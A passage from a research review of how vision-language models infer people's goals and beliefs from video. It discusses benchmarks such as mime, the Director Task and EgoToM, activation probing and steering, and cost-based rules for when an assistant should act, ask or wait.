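where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are lists of $d$ numbers that the model computes from the two tokens. This has the same form as the Boltzmann formula for choices. The weights add up to 1, so giving more to the words of the question leaves less for the image. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, adds one to its answer and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

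Sampling, shrinking and merging can permanently remove information about the glance. If that information reaches the language model but receives almost no weight, a different question might still lead the model to use it.

Keeping more visual detail takes more computation. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, measured this tradeoff on three short animations. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 16,594 tokens for 64 separate frames and 1,416 for 16 small frames tiled into one picture. The researchers scored how closely its descriptions matched those it wrote after receiving the full video. The separate frames scored 88.2% and the tiled frames 85.8%. The difference was small, but the animations showed only two moving triangles, and the tiled format could lose more in a scene with many small details, such as a kitchen.

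### Naming a goal without scoring the alternatives

BIP-ALM and CLIPS separate perception from planning. If they infer the wrong goal, a researcher can find the mistake by checking the recorded state and the likelihood of each action. But they can only choose from a fixed list of goals, whereas a VLM can name a goal that nobody listed, such as "hot chocolate".

The VLM does not give a likelihood for each goal. A researcher can read the probability the model gives the word "tea", but this number combines the evidence with the prior. It could be high because the model used the glance at the teapot, or because most people who boil kettles in its training data were making tea. An assistant in a household of coffee drinkers would need to distinguish these cases, because the prior from the training data would not fit that household.

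Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026), in *IntentVLM*, kept the open list but split the work between two VLMs. One watches the video and proposes candidate goals, and the system keeps the top five. The other receives the video and the candidates and estimates

$$P_\theta(G_k \mid V, Q, \mathcal{G})$$

Here $G_k$ is one candidate, $V$ is the video, $Q$ is the question, $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of candidates and $\theta$ is the model's trained weights. The model estimates the posterior over the candidates directly, without deriving it from a plan or a likelihood.

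Both models are versions of Qwen3-VL with a small set of extra weights. The researchers trained these weights on IntentQA, a collection of videos with five-option questions about why people act and what they do before and after. The proposing model learned to write all five options, so most of its training was in writing plausible wrong answers.

When the selecting model was given IntentQA's own options, it answered 85.2% of the test questions correctly. People had scored 78.5% in an earlier study, and the best earlier system 57.6%. But a GPT model had scored 51.6% without seeing the videos, when guessing would give 20%, so many of the answers can be worked out from the wording alone. Training on similar questions may have taught the selecting model to rely on the wording too, and only testing the trained model without the videos would show how much. The 85.2% also doesn't measure how well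 the model proposes goals, because the options came with the question.

The results were much weaker without answer options. Rahimi and colleagues compared each answer with a reference answer, using one measure of overall meaning and three that compare words or phrases. On shared words, the two-stage system scored 19.2 out of 100 on the test questions, compared with 13.2 for a single Qwen3-VL model trained to answer directly. The same model without extra training scored 19.8 and beat the two-stage system on the other three measures too. On this evidence, splitting the task made up for some of the harm done by the training but didn't improve on the original model. Counting shared words is also a poor way to judge a stated goal, since "make tea" and "brew a hot drink" have none in common.

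*Beyond the Cartesian Illusion* (Zhou and Kong, 2026) reports a clearer gain from separating perception and reasoning. In its test, the system sees through one person's camera and must work out where a second person thinks the first one is. The answer depends on which way the second person is facing, because someone with their back turned can only go by sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 34% of the time when it answered in one step from video and sound. Guessing would score between 25% and 33%. Accuracy rose to 51% when Gemini only described the scene and DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, reasoned from the description. Some of the gain may have come from using a second model.

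Perception remained the weak point. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified which way the second person was facing 59.7% of the time from video alone and 50.9% with sound added, so it must have combined the two badly. Larger models in WAGIBench filtered out irrelevant channels better than small ones, but scale had not removed the problem by 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the strongest models and still had it.

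### Movement without objects or words

When a person is holding a teabag, the object nearly gives away their goal. Mime removes such objects, which are the easiest clues to the answer. For *MIMEQA*, Li, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues collected 101 mime videos, averaging about four and a half minutes, and wrote 806 open-ended questions about them. One question is why a man told a woman to look the other way, and the answer is that he wanted to steal her food. GPT-4o marked responses to the questions, and its marks matched a human marker's 92% of the time.

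These are the percentages of correct answers with and without the video:

| Observer | All questions, with video | All questions, without video | Intention questions, with video |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.0 | – | 87.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.3 | 15.5 | 31.6 |
| GPT-4o | 31.3 | 18.1 | 28.5 |
| InternVL2.5 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 22.2 |

InternVL2.5 gained one percentage point from the video, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 23, so the stronger models did use the video. But they still depended on words, as Gemini scored 44.8% on videos with meaningful text, such as a banner announcing the topic, and 31.8% on the rest.

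Li and colleagues examined the errors of an earlier model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 20 of the videos. About 40% of the errors came from failing to recognise an imagined object, and about 16% came from following the question and ignoring the video. In one performance, surgeons use their phones during an operation and leave one inside the patient. When asked how the surgeons' actions fit with their professionalism, the model praised them for performing surgery and mourning the patient.

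In another video, a man lifts two imaginary children onto his shoulders and juggles them. When the question mentioned only his raised hands, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered that he was swinging on a trapeze. When the question mentioned the children, the model correctly identified the juggling. It could follow the movement once it was told what the imaginary objects were. Asking models to reason step by step did not improve their performance.

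Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, found a similar gap between people and VLMs on 86 mimed actions, recorded by motion capture and shown with varied characters, backgrounds and viewpoints. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and mime is harder to interpret than most of what a kitchen assistant sees. The closest everyday case is someone with a full mouth who asks for a drink by tipping an imaginary cup.

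Zhang and colleagues tested nine newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on silent animations of two triangles. In some clips, one triangle coaxes, mocks or deceives the other. In others, one chases or follows the other, and in the rest, both drift at random. Each model received 16 numbered frames from a clip, combined in one picture, and described what was happening. Three language models scored from 0 to 5 how much intention each description attributed to the triangles.

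On the clips of coaxing and deceiving, the models averaged 2.3, compared with 4.3 for adults in an earlier study. They came much closer to the adults on the chasing clips. The comparison is rough because the adults watched moving clips and human raters scored their descriptions.

In a further test, four of the models made little use of the order of events. Reversing the frames lowered their average score for coaxing and deceiving only from 2.65 to 2.56, while showing a single still frame lowered it to 1.96. *EgoIntent* also found that only one of its four models clearly benefited from seeing frames in the correct order.

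### Choosing what another person can see

If a person asks for "the largest mug", an open cupboard door may hide the largest one from them but not from the assistant. The person probably means the largest mug they can see, and reaching for the hidden one would be an *egocentric error*.

Psychologists study this error in people with the Director Task, which Zhang and colleagues adapted for the same nine models. Each of twelve pictures shows three coloured blocks, a figure called the director and a partition that hides one block from the director. In one picture, the director asks for the largest block to be moved to the right, but the largest of the three is the one the director can't see. In separate prompts, the models had to report which blocks the director could see, choose a block to move, or do both in turn.

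Without written reasoning, the models reported the visible blocks correctly 71% of the time, but chose the right block only 12% of the time and the hidden one 78% of the time. Seven models never chose the right block, Claude Opus 4.7 chose it once, and Gemini 3.0 Pro chose it every time. When the researchers removed the partition, all seven models they retested chose correctly in all twelve scenes, so the failure was not one of basic vision.

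Several models did much better when they answered the visibility question first. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each rose from 0 to 10 correct choices out of 12, and Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 0 to 12, but GPT-5.4 stayed at 0. Across all nine models, the share of correct choices rose to 59%. This suggests that models can work out what another person can see but don't use that information unless prompted.

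A later study, which shares three of its researchers with the first, casts doubt on that conclusion. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, used 160 scenes and asked for each choice with and without the visibility question, changing nothing else in the prompt. They also tried a version that stated that the director didn't know about the hidden blocks and was referring only to visible ones. These are some of the percentages of replies that chose the hidden block:

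| Model | Without the question | With the question | With the question and the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 91.9 | 1.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3 | 78.3 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9 | 41.8 | 2.5 |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8 | 20.4 | 18.1 |

Here the visibility question made most models worse. Guo and colleagues think the question changed how the models read the request. After a question about the director's view, "Which number will you move?" can be read as a question about the model's own view. Rewording it as "Which number does the director want you to move?" lowered hidden-block choices by 12 to 76 points on six GPT models. Qwen3.8-27B's written reasoning fits this explanation, because in 318 of its 334 hidden-block choices it treated the chosen block as hidden from the director.

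Muse Glimmer-30B seems instead to have misjudged what the director could see. With the statement in place, every time it chose the hidden block, it had also reported that the director could see that block.

Both studies tested GPT-5.5. Without the visibility question, it chose the hidden block in 10 of 12 scenes in the first study and in 2% of replies in the second. The second study let models reason before answering, explained when the director could see a block, and used different pictures and wording, so the cause of the difference is unclear. But the 78% evidently applies to one set of prompts and isn't a general error rate for these models. The strongest model in the second study, GPT-6 Astra, chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies even with the visibility question.

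Adding the statement is an easy precaution for anyone building an assistant, but it doesn't prevent every error. With it, the six GPT models chose the right block in 53% to 96% of replies. In most of the remaining errors, they chose the visible block with the largest number painted on it, a different misreading of "largest".

### Sending and reading signals

Answering questions about someone's view is easier than acting on it from moment to moment. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) placed two agents in a virtual room with two boxes, one of which held a reward. One agent knew where the reward was and had to help or mislead the other through movement, gaze, facial expression and, every third round, speech. After ten rounds, the box nearest the other agent opened.

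The study ran 200 trials on each of 13 models, 11 of them VLMs. Most of the VLMs did not move and look in ways that consistently pointed to either box. Even when one agent gave usable signals, the other tended not to act on them. Several models favoured the same box from trial to trial. A system with a hand-built module for tracking beliefs succeeded in every condition, so the task was possible.

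Yan and colleagues then removed the images. The signals from InternVL3.5-8B improved, and MiniCPM-V4.5's behaviour barely changed. The prompts also described the positions in the room in words, so the images may have added little, but that doesn't explain why InternVL3.5-8B's signals were worse with them. The VLMs in the study were all open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (trained weights), so the study doesn't show whether models like GPT-6 Astra would do better.

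### Text dominance and how to measure it

A model that behaves the same way without its images may be ignoring them or unable to interpret them. Researchers distinguish the two by giving the model visual and language inputs that conflict. *EgoArgus* added false dialogue to video and found that VLMs tended to follow the words, a pattern called text dominance.

Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, ran a conflict test on ten omni-modal models, which accept text, images and sound. Each of the 1,000 examples combined three unrelated inputs, for instance a sentence about a squawking bird, a picture of a vehicle and the sound of a musical instrument. The model had to choose which of three options best described the example, and each option matched one input. The *modality selection rate* of a channel $m$ is the share of answers that match it:

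$$\text{MSR}(m) = \frac{\text{answers that match channel } m}{\text{all conflicting examples}}$$

A model with no preference would choose each channel about 33% of the time. Eight of the ten models chose the image more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in 72% of examples and the text in 7%. Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 and Qwen3-Omni leaned slightly towards text, at 52%, but when the researchers left out the sound, all ten models preferred the image. No model chose the sound in more than about a fifth of the examples with all three channels, although this may be partly because the models have difficulty recognising sounds.

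These results show that text dominance isn't universal, but the study included no ordinary VLMs for comparison, so it can't establish that adding sound to a model eliminates the problem. Its examples also had no right answer. A model that favors a picture over an unrelated sentence could still accept a false remark from the person it is helping, such as a claim that a running tap is off.

A fixed preference for images would also cause errors. Suppose the tap is equally likely to be on or off, people's remarks about it are right 80% of the time, and the camera is right 95% of the time in good light. If the person says the tap is off and the camera shows it running, the odds that it is running are (95/5) × (20/80) = 4.75 to 1, a probability of 83%. In dim light, where the camera might be right only 60% of the time, the probability falls to 27%, and the assistant should believe the person.

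## What has been found inside the models

Conflict tests show which input a model follows when the inputs disagree, but not how it reaches an answer when they agree. A model's correct answer that a person filling a kettle wants tea may be based on the video, on what people usually want, or on the wording of the options. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model represented the person's goal.

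Some researchers examine the model's internal calculations. They need access to the weights, so nearly all of this work is on small open models.

### Reading activations and changing them

As a VLM processes its input, each layer produces lists of numbers called *activations*. Each layer also has several *attention heads*, which compute separate sets of attention weights and produce separate activations. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from activations, such as whether the person in a clip wants tea or a hot-water bottle. Many probes use logistic regression:

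$$P(\text{tea} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \cdot x + b)}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, and training sets the values of $\theta$ and $b$. Moving $x$ in the direction defined by the list $\theta$ raises the predicted probability of tea.

If the probe does well on new clips, the activations contain something that separates the two groups, but it may not be the person's goal. For example, if every tea clip shows a teapot and no other clip does, a probe that detects teapots will be right every time. The probe also can't show whether the model uses the information when it answers.

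An intervention changes the activations to see whether the answer changes. One kind, *steering*, adds a multiple of the probe's direction:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

The number $\sigma$ measures how much the activations normally vary in that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Another kind, *patching*, replaces activations with those from a different input. If the answer changes, the altered activations can affect it. But the model may not normally use them to produce its answer, and they may represent something other than what the researchers had in mind.

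### GridToM and beliefs about a hidden move

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, applied both techniques to GridToM, a test that covers beliefs rather than goals. Its 1,296 short videos show two coloured triangles moving between three rooms in a gridworld. In one story, the yellow triangle watches the white one enter the red room, then goes into the green room. The white triangle then moves to the purple room. If yellow left its door open, it saw the move and believes white is in the purple room. If it closed the door, it still believes white is in the red room. The accompanying text indicates whether yellow could see out.

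To find the relevant attention heads, the researchers gave the model stories with correct and incorrect statements about what a triangle believed, and trained a probe on every head. Many heads from the middle layers onwards separated correct from incorrect statements well. They then steered the most accurate heads while the model answered new questions. The table shows the percentages correct before and after steering. "Both" means the model answered both the open-door and closed-door versions of a story correctly.

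| Model and input | Door open | Door closed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, video and text | 53.2 → 63.8 | 42.8 → 51.6 | 0.8 → 22.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, video only | 50.8 → 54.4 | 48.2 → 51.2 | 0.4 → 16.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, text only | 40.8 | 56.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, video and text | 26.6 → 60.4 | 97.0 → 97.4 | 23.6 → 31.2 |
| Qwen2-VL, video only | 52.2 → 53.8 | 48.6 → 52.2 | 5.2 → 18.6 |
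| Qwen2-VL, text only | 48.6 | 66.2 | 14.8 |

The text-only rows have no second figure because the researchers did not steer the models in that condition. People got both versions right 99.8% of the time with video and text, 84.6% with video only and 96.6% with text only.

The last column is the most informative. Before steering, LLaVA-NeXT-Video almost never got both versions of a story right, because it gave the same answer whether the door was open or closed. Steering raised that score, but it stayed below the 25% expected from random guessing. Some of the gain could have come from the model varying its answers more, not from better understanding what yellow saw.

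The steered figures for Qwen2-VL with video and text can't all come from the same set of answers. A model that is right on 60.4% of one version and 97.4% of the other must get both right in at least 57.8% of pairs, but the reported figure is 31.2%. The researchers may have used a different steering setting for each column.

It is also unclear what the probes detected. For the closed-door stories, the correct examples used video from the triangle's own viewpoint, which hides everything beyond the door, while the incorrect ones used video of the whole scene. A probe could tell the two apart by detecting the hidden area. The examples also paired true statements with false ones, so the direction might represent correctness in general. Steering towards the all-seeing viewpoint helped less than steering towards the triangle's own, which is some evidence that the direction mattered.

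### When a belief doesn't reach the action

Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026), in *CARD*, tested whether steering a belief also changes the action a model recommends. In their gridworld, an agent holds a lever that keeps a gate open while a traveller crosses. The agent should let go once it has seen the traveller cross. The researchers asked four VLMs whether the agent saw the crossing and whether it should release the lever.

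Probes recovered the agent's belief with 78% to 94% accuracy, while probes trained on random labels performed at chance. The models still answered badly when the traveller crossed out of the agent's sight. InternVL2.5 got only 2% of those belief questions right, although a probe on its activations was 93% accurate. When asked about the lever, all four models gave nearly the same answer, "don't release", whatever had happened.

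Steering along the belief direction shifted the scores of three of the models by 15 to 41 percentage points on the belief question and by at most 5 on the lever question. Majumdar and colleagues call the lever question "intent", but it is about the agent's next action rather than anyone's goal. The result still matters for assistants, because a method that improves an assistant's answers about a person's beliefs may not make the assistant any more helpful.

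### VisionToM and goals in first-person video

VisionToM, the method in *Video-Only ToM*, steers a VLM without changing its weights as the model answers EgoToM's questions about a camera wearer's goal, belief and next actions. The model receives 24 frames, the question and the answer options.

VisionToM combines two adjustments. For visual attention, the researchers altered the pixels of each frame slightly, in a pattern calculated to make the model answer wrongly. They recorded how each head's activations differed between the original and altered frames, and averaged the differences into a direction pointing back towards the originals. For reasoning, they kept the video fixed and compared activations for the right answer with those for the wrong ones. Wrong answers differ from one another, so the researchers sorted their activations into clusters and trained a small network for each cluster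 to move them towards those of the right answer. They learned both adjustments from 30% of the questions and tested them on the rest:

| Model | Goal | Belief | Next actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 61.5 → 74.5 | 38.9 → 45.3 | 24.0 → 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9 → 88.9 | 35.6 → 42.0 | 31.1 → 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.0 → 91.5 | 43.6 → 59.8 | 37.1 → 57.3 |

The test portion has about 246 goal questions, so the smaller Qwen model's gain of 2 points is about five questions. LLaVA-NeXT-Video's gain of 13 points is more convincing. Random adjustments left its goal score at 62.1%, and reversing the learned adjustments lowered it to 50.6%. The visual adjustment alone raised the goal score to 73.2% but barely changed the scores for belief and next actions.

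These controls show that the learned directions affect the answers, but not that they represent goals. Both adjustments come from contrasting right answers with wrong ones, since the altered frames were designed to cause errors. A language model wrote EgoToM's answer options, and the right ones may share a style that the reasoning adjustment picked up. A question-only control on the steered model would test this.

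The researchers tested VisionToM on *MMToM-QA* using only the videos. With adjustments learned from that dataset, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 29.3% to 62.0% on goals and from 47.0% to 70.7% on beliefs. Adjustments learned on EgoToM raised its belief score to 64.3%, so the adjustments aren't entirely specific to one set of questions. But always giving the same answer would score 67% on those belief questions, so neither of the improved belief scores is strong evidence of reasoning.

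Steering can help in another way when models answer questions without options to choose from. Two language models judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers about goals, the share that were true rose only from 76.1% to 78.2%, while the share that were informative rose from 14.2% to 45.9%. The model had often declined to answer, and steering mostly made it give an answer. LLaVA-NeXT-Video's answers about goals were nearly all informative already, and the share that were also true rose from 8.5% to 27.2%.

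### Probes for what a person wants

Few studies probe directly for another person's goal. The closest is *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026), a single-author preprint that uses only text. In each message, the sender shares something they have made, and an earlier sentence shows whether they want recognition or criticism. The message ends with the same words whichever the sender wants, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now," so a probe at the end can't identify the goal from the last few words alone.

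Kwon trained the probe on seven pairs of phrasings and tested it on an eighth pair. In one middle layer of Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was right every time, while a classifier that only counted words scored 48%. When the sender implied the goal, by saying the object was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio, probes on six models scored 87% to 95%, while the word-counting classifier scored 65%.

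The model often encoded this information without using it in its replies. Qwen2.5-3B gave unwanted feedback to about a third of the senders who wanted recognition. Steering a later layer raised the share of suitable replies from 65% to 98%. But in two Qwen models, the same steering also reduced responses to explicit requests for criticism, and the share of these senders who received feedback fell from nearly 80% to about 10%. Kwon argues that the steering direction represents the sender's intent, because it is almost unrelated to a separately measured direction for giving feedback.

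The result was also less clear for whether a person wanted sympathy or a solution. Probes could tell these two goals apart 71% to 86% of the time, but steering along the learned direction worked no better than steering along random ones.

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a small model on records of agents moving around a gridworld, without subgoal labels. Probes identified the current subgoal about half the time from the middle layers, compared with 30% earlier in the network. This resembles inferring goals from actions, but the model was not a VLM and the agents were not people. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) probed the image tokens for each object in a picture to find out whether a request referred to that object. The probes succeeded when the prompt included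 the request and stayed at chance when it didn't, so they weren't just recognising the objects. However, identifying the object a person means is only part of inferring what they want it for.

### Tracing an answer to the image or the text

Patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, can show where the information behind an answer is stored. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) used it on nine models with pairs of pictures, such as a blue banana and an ordinary yellow one. Copying only the activations at the text tokens changed 0% to 2% of the answers, while copying only the activations at the image tokens had most of the effect of copying them all.

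The path that visual information takes through a vision-language model depends on the question. In the patching tests of *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the information that decided the answer was in the image tokens at least 96% of the time when models had to recognise something, and in the text tokens at least 95% of the time when they had to say where one object was relative to another. An answer that depends on text tokens may still come from the picture, because attention copies visual information into them. Researchers therefore have to change the picture to find out whether the model used it at all.

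Attention maps are weaker evidence because they involve no intervention. In the *ToM4AI 2026* workshop proceedings, Heejeong Nam compared direct requests with hints about the same object. In one attention head of LLaVA-1.5, the overlap between the most attended area and the intended object fell from 0.058 for requests to 0.043 for hints, where 1 would be a perfect match, although total attention to the image rose. Some decline was likely because Nam had chosen the head for its performance on direct requests. The model also answered 98% of the direct requests correctly despite the low overlap, so the map is a poor guide to what information the model used.

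None of these experiments traces how a model reaches an answer about a person's goal in a video. *From Vision to Language* (2026) describes a suitable technique, which blocks the flow of information from video tokens to particular words in the answer options. Applied to the question about the kettle, it could show whether the model still chooses "tea" when it can't connect that word to the video.

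### Controls for a study of goals

An intervention may improve a model's answers through a process the model doesn't normally use. Chulo and Joshi (2025), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, steered a small language model and raised its accuracy on belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%. Probes detected more activity linked to emotion and less linked to analysis, and the researchers concluded that emotional understanding underlies success on these questions. But they measured only what steering changed. To show that the model normally depends on the emotional activity, they would need to suppress that activity in an unsteered model and see whether its correct answers disappeared.

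In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on a coding model's own next step, such as checking for palindromes. The model still usually carried out the step when only 122 selected heads in the upper layers could read the description of it. It also usually did so when the researchers blocked those 122 heads instead, and performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250. A set of heads can therefore be enough for a task without being necessary for it.

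Probes also need checking, because a powerful one might solve the task itself from raw details in the activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore compared how well probes of different sizes predicted an agent's next moves. The largest was not consistently the best, which suggests that the probes weren't computing the route themselves.

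A convincing study of goals could borrow Kwon's design. In each pair of clips, a person would take out a teabag in one and a hot-water bottle in the other, and both clips would end with the same footage of the person filling a kettle. Researchers would train a probe on some kitchens and test it on others, with different objects and wording. They would also include clips in which the person only moves the teabag out of the way. They would then patch activations from one clip into its partner, using random patches of the same size for comparison. If the patched activations encoded the goal, the model should change both its answer about what the person wants and what it offers to fetch, while still correctly reporting the colour of the kettle.

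## Acting, asking or waiting when the goal is uncertain

An assistant that has inferred several possible goals still has to choose what to do. It could simply help with the most probable goal, but a better rule is to choose the help with the lowest expected cost:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a} \sum_{g} P(g \mid \text{evidence})\, C(a, g)$$

$C(a, g)$ is the loss from action $a$ if the goal is $g$, such as the number of seconds the person loses. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 55% probability that a person wants tea with milk and a 45% probability that they want black coffee. If the assistant fetches the milk, the person loses 10 seconds if they want tea and 40 if they want coffee. If it fetches a mug, they lose 20 seconds if they want tea and 10 if they want coffee. The expected loss is 23.5 seconds for the milk and 15.5 for the mug, so the assistant should fetch the mug, even though fetching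 the milk is better for the more likely goal.

### How CLIPS chooses its help

CLIPS applies this rule to its posterior over goals and joint plans:

$$a^{r*}_t = \arg\min_{a^r_t}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\hat{Q}_{\pi}(s_t, a^h_t, a^r_t)\big]$$

$\hat{Q}_{\pi}$ is the planner's estimate of the cost of reaching the goal under joint plan $\pi$, given the person's action $a^h_t$ and the assistant's action $a^r_t$. CLIPS averages this estimate over the plans, weighting each plan by its probability, and takes the action with the lowest average.

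In one gridworld problem from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. Only one leads to both the blue gem and the green gem, so CLIPS unlocks that one without having to determine which gem the person wants.

An assistant can therefore help more reliably than it infers the goal. In the gridworld, CLIPS gave the true gem an average probability of 0.74, but its choices of keys and doors scored 0.97 for both precision (the share of its choices that were right) and recall (the share of the right choices that it made). People scored 0.83 for precision and 0.85 for recall.

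The table gives the other assistants' results as multiples of CLIPS's. Plan length is the time the pair took to reach the goal, and the person's cost counts only the person's own actions. The literal assistant followed the instruction without considering the goal.

| Assistant | Gridworld, plan length | Gridworld, person's cost | VirtualHome, plan length | VirtualHome, person's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
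| Words only | 1.26 | 1.18 | 1.33 | 1.35 |
| Actions only | 1.68 | 1.46 | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| Literal | 1.55 | 1.58 | 1.48 | 1.54 |

In the gridworld, the other assistants' plans thus took 1.26 to 1.68 times as long. The simulated person mostly followed a joint plan to the true goal, as CLIPS assumes people do. The researchers fixed each assistant's posterior before it began to help. An actions-only assistant that kept watching might have narrowed the gap, since actions reveal more as a task goes on.

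### Why this rule never asks a question

CLIPS scores actions for each goal separately, as if the assistant will know the goal from the next step onwards, so it places no value on finding out the goal. A question takes time and leaves the kitchen as it was, so it could never score better than standing still. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose that future assistants plan over their own possible beliefs, which would let them ask questions or take other actions to gain information.

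The value of a question $q$ is the expected cost it saves by allowing a better choice:

$$V(q) = \min_a \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[C(a,g)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\Big[\min_a \mathbb{E}_{g \mid \text{answer}}\big[C(a,g)\big]\Big]$$

The first term is the expected cost of the best action now. The second is the expected cost of the best action after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The assistant should ask if $V(q)$ exceeds the cost of asking.

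Suppose someone has boiled the kettle, and the assistant estimates a 60% chance that they want tea and a 40% chance that they want to fill a hot-water bottle. The person loses 30 seconds if the assistant fetches the wrong item and no time if it fetches the right one. If it fetches a mug now, they lose 0.4 × 30 = 12 seconds on average. A question takes 5 seconds of their attention and gets a reliable answer, so asking saves them an average of 7 seconds.

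Now suppose the person is about to walk to a cupboard. The assistant will see which one in 2 seconds, and people go to the cupboard that matches their goal 95% of the time. If the assistant waits and then acts on what it sees, it will be wrong 5% of the time, so it will lose an average of 2 + 0.05 × 30 = 3.5 seconds, less than if it asked or acted at once. But if the person's next action would be the same for either goal, such as switching off the kettle, waiting 2 seconds and then fetching the mug would lose an average of 14 seconds, more than acting at once.

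The best choice also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If fetching the wrong item wasted only 10 seconds, acting immediately would waste 4 seconds on average, less than the 5 seconds that asking takes. The assistant is 60% sure in both cases, so a fixed rule such as "ask when less than 70% sure" would lead to the wrong choice in one of them.

Dong, Hu and colleagues make the same criticism of confidence thresholds in *Value of Information* (2026). Their language-model agents ask a question when its expected benefit outweighs the mental effort of answering it. On guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, leading by up to 1.36 points of utility when the penalty for asking was high. Utility combines the quality of the result with that penalty, so a higher score doesn't always mean that the agents completed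 more tasks.

The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) measures the benefit of a question differently, by how much the possible answers would reduce the entropy of its beliefs about the goal. This measure is easier to calculate because the robot doesn't need to know how bad each mistake would be, but it can favour useless questions. If tea and coffee are equally likely and both need the same mug, asking which one the person wants removes one bit of uncertainty without changing what the assistant should fetch.

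### Helping while waiting

An agent can do useful work while it waits for more evidence about a person's goal. In *Uncertainty-Resilient Active Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants* (2025), a robot brings parts to a worker who is assembling one of several types of model hotel. The robot doesn't know which type, so it often brings the parts they have in common first and holds back the others until it has seen more. Like unlocking the door that leads to two gems, this is useful for more than one possible goal. The robot is cautious partly because its designers gave it a risk-averse reward structure, which they accept can cause delays.

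*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) argues that a robot that only observes a person can remain uncertain about their goal for much of a task. Its robot instead steers the person towards points where their next action will distinguish between the possible goals. For example, an assistant in a kitchen could put a mug and a hot-water bottle side by side and see which one the person picks up. This takes the person less effort than answering a question, but they may not realise that the assistant is testing them.

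A limit on questions can also give an agent more reason to wait. Some of the robots in *PACT* (2026) can ask only a limited number of questions a day. They ask "What is your true intent?" when their predictions conflict or don't fit their information about the person. A robot that asks about tea at breakfast might have no questions left for something more important in the evening.

### Recognising that a question is needed

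An assistant must notice an ambiguity before it can calculate the value of asking about it. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) tests this with a user who wants a particular green cup but says only "Bring the cup". The agent has to explore the home, notice that several cups fit the request and find the right one with as few questions as possible. The researchers trained VLMs to do this by reinforcement learning, using rewards generated by a language model.

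An assistant can resolve some ambiguous instructions without asking. It can use common sense to work out which of two dishes is safe in the oven, but not which of two teas somebody prefers. *AmbiK* (2025), a text-only set of kitchen tasks, therefore classifies ambiguities by the knowledge needed to resolve them, and a model is supposed to ask about only some of them. All three ambiguity-detection methods it tested had difficulty.

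Agents need vision to decide whether to ask, because an instruction's ambiguity can depend on the surroundings. An agent told to "bring the mug" doesn't need to ask which one if there is only one mug. But *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) found that agents answering questions about their surroundings often failed to recognise when a question was ambiguous, and relied more on cues in the wording than on what they saw. Larger models, different prompts, more reasoning and extra training brought only superficial improvements.

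### Deciding when to speak

All these agents start from a request or a shared task, and WAGIBench assumes that the wearer has just asked for help. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) treats unprompted assistance as a separate level of initiative, in which nobody has given the robot a goal. Without a request, an assistant has to decide at every moment whether to speak.

False alarms are a serious problem because an assistant should stay silent most of the time. Suppose it decides every second for an hour whether to speak, and help would be welcome at 10 of those 3,600 moments. If it speaks at all 10 and at 1% of the others, it will interrupt about 36 times when help isn't welcome, and only about 22% of its remarks will be welcome.

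*EgoPro-Bench* (Ran, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models speak only when help is appropriate. It uses 2,400 first-person videos, most of which come with a simulated user's profile and memories. Models watched each video frame by frame and had to speak once in each period when help was appropriate. Ten existing models spoke in 73% to 100% of these periods, but only about 7% to 15% of their remarks came at an appropriate time. Size didn't solve the problem, since only 9% of remarks from the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL were well timed.

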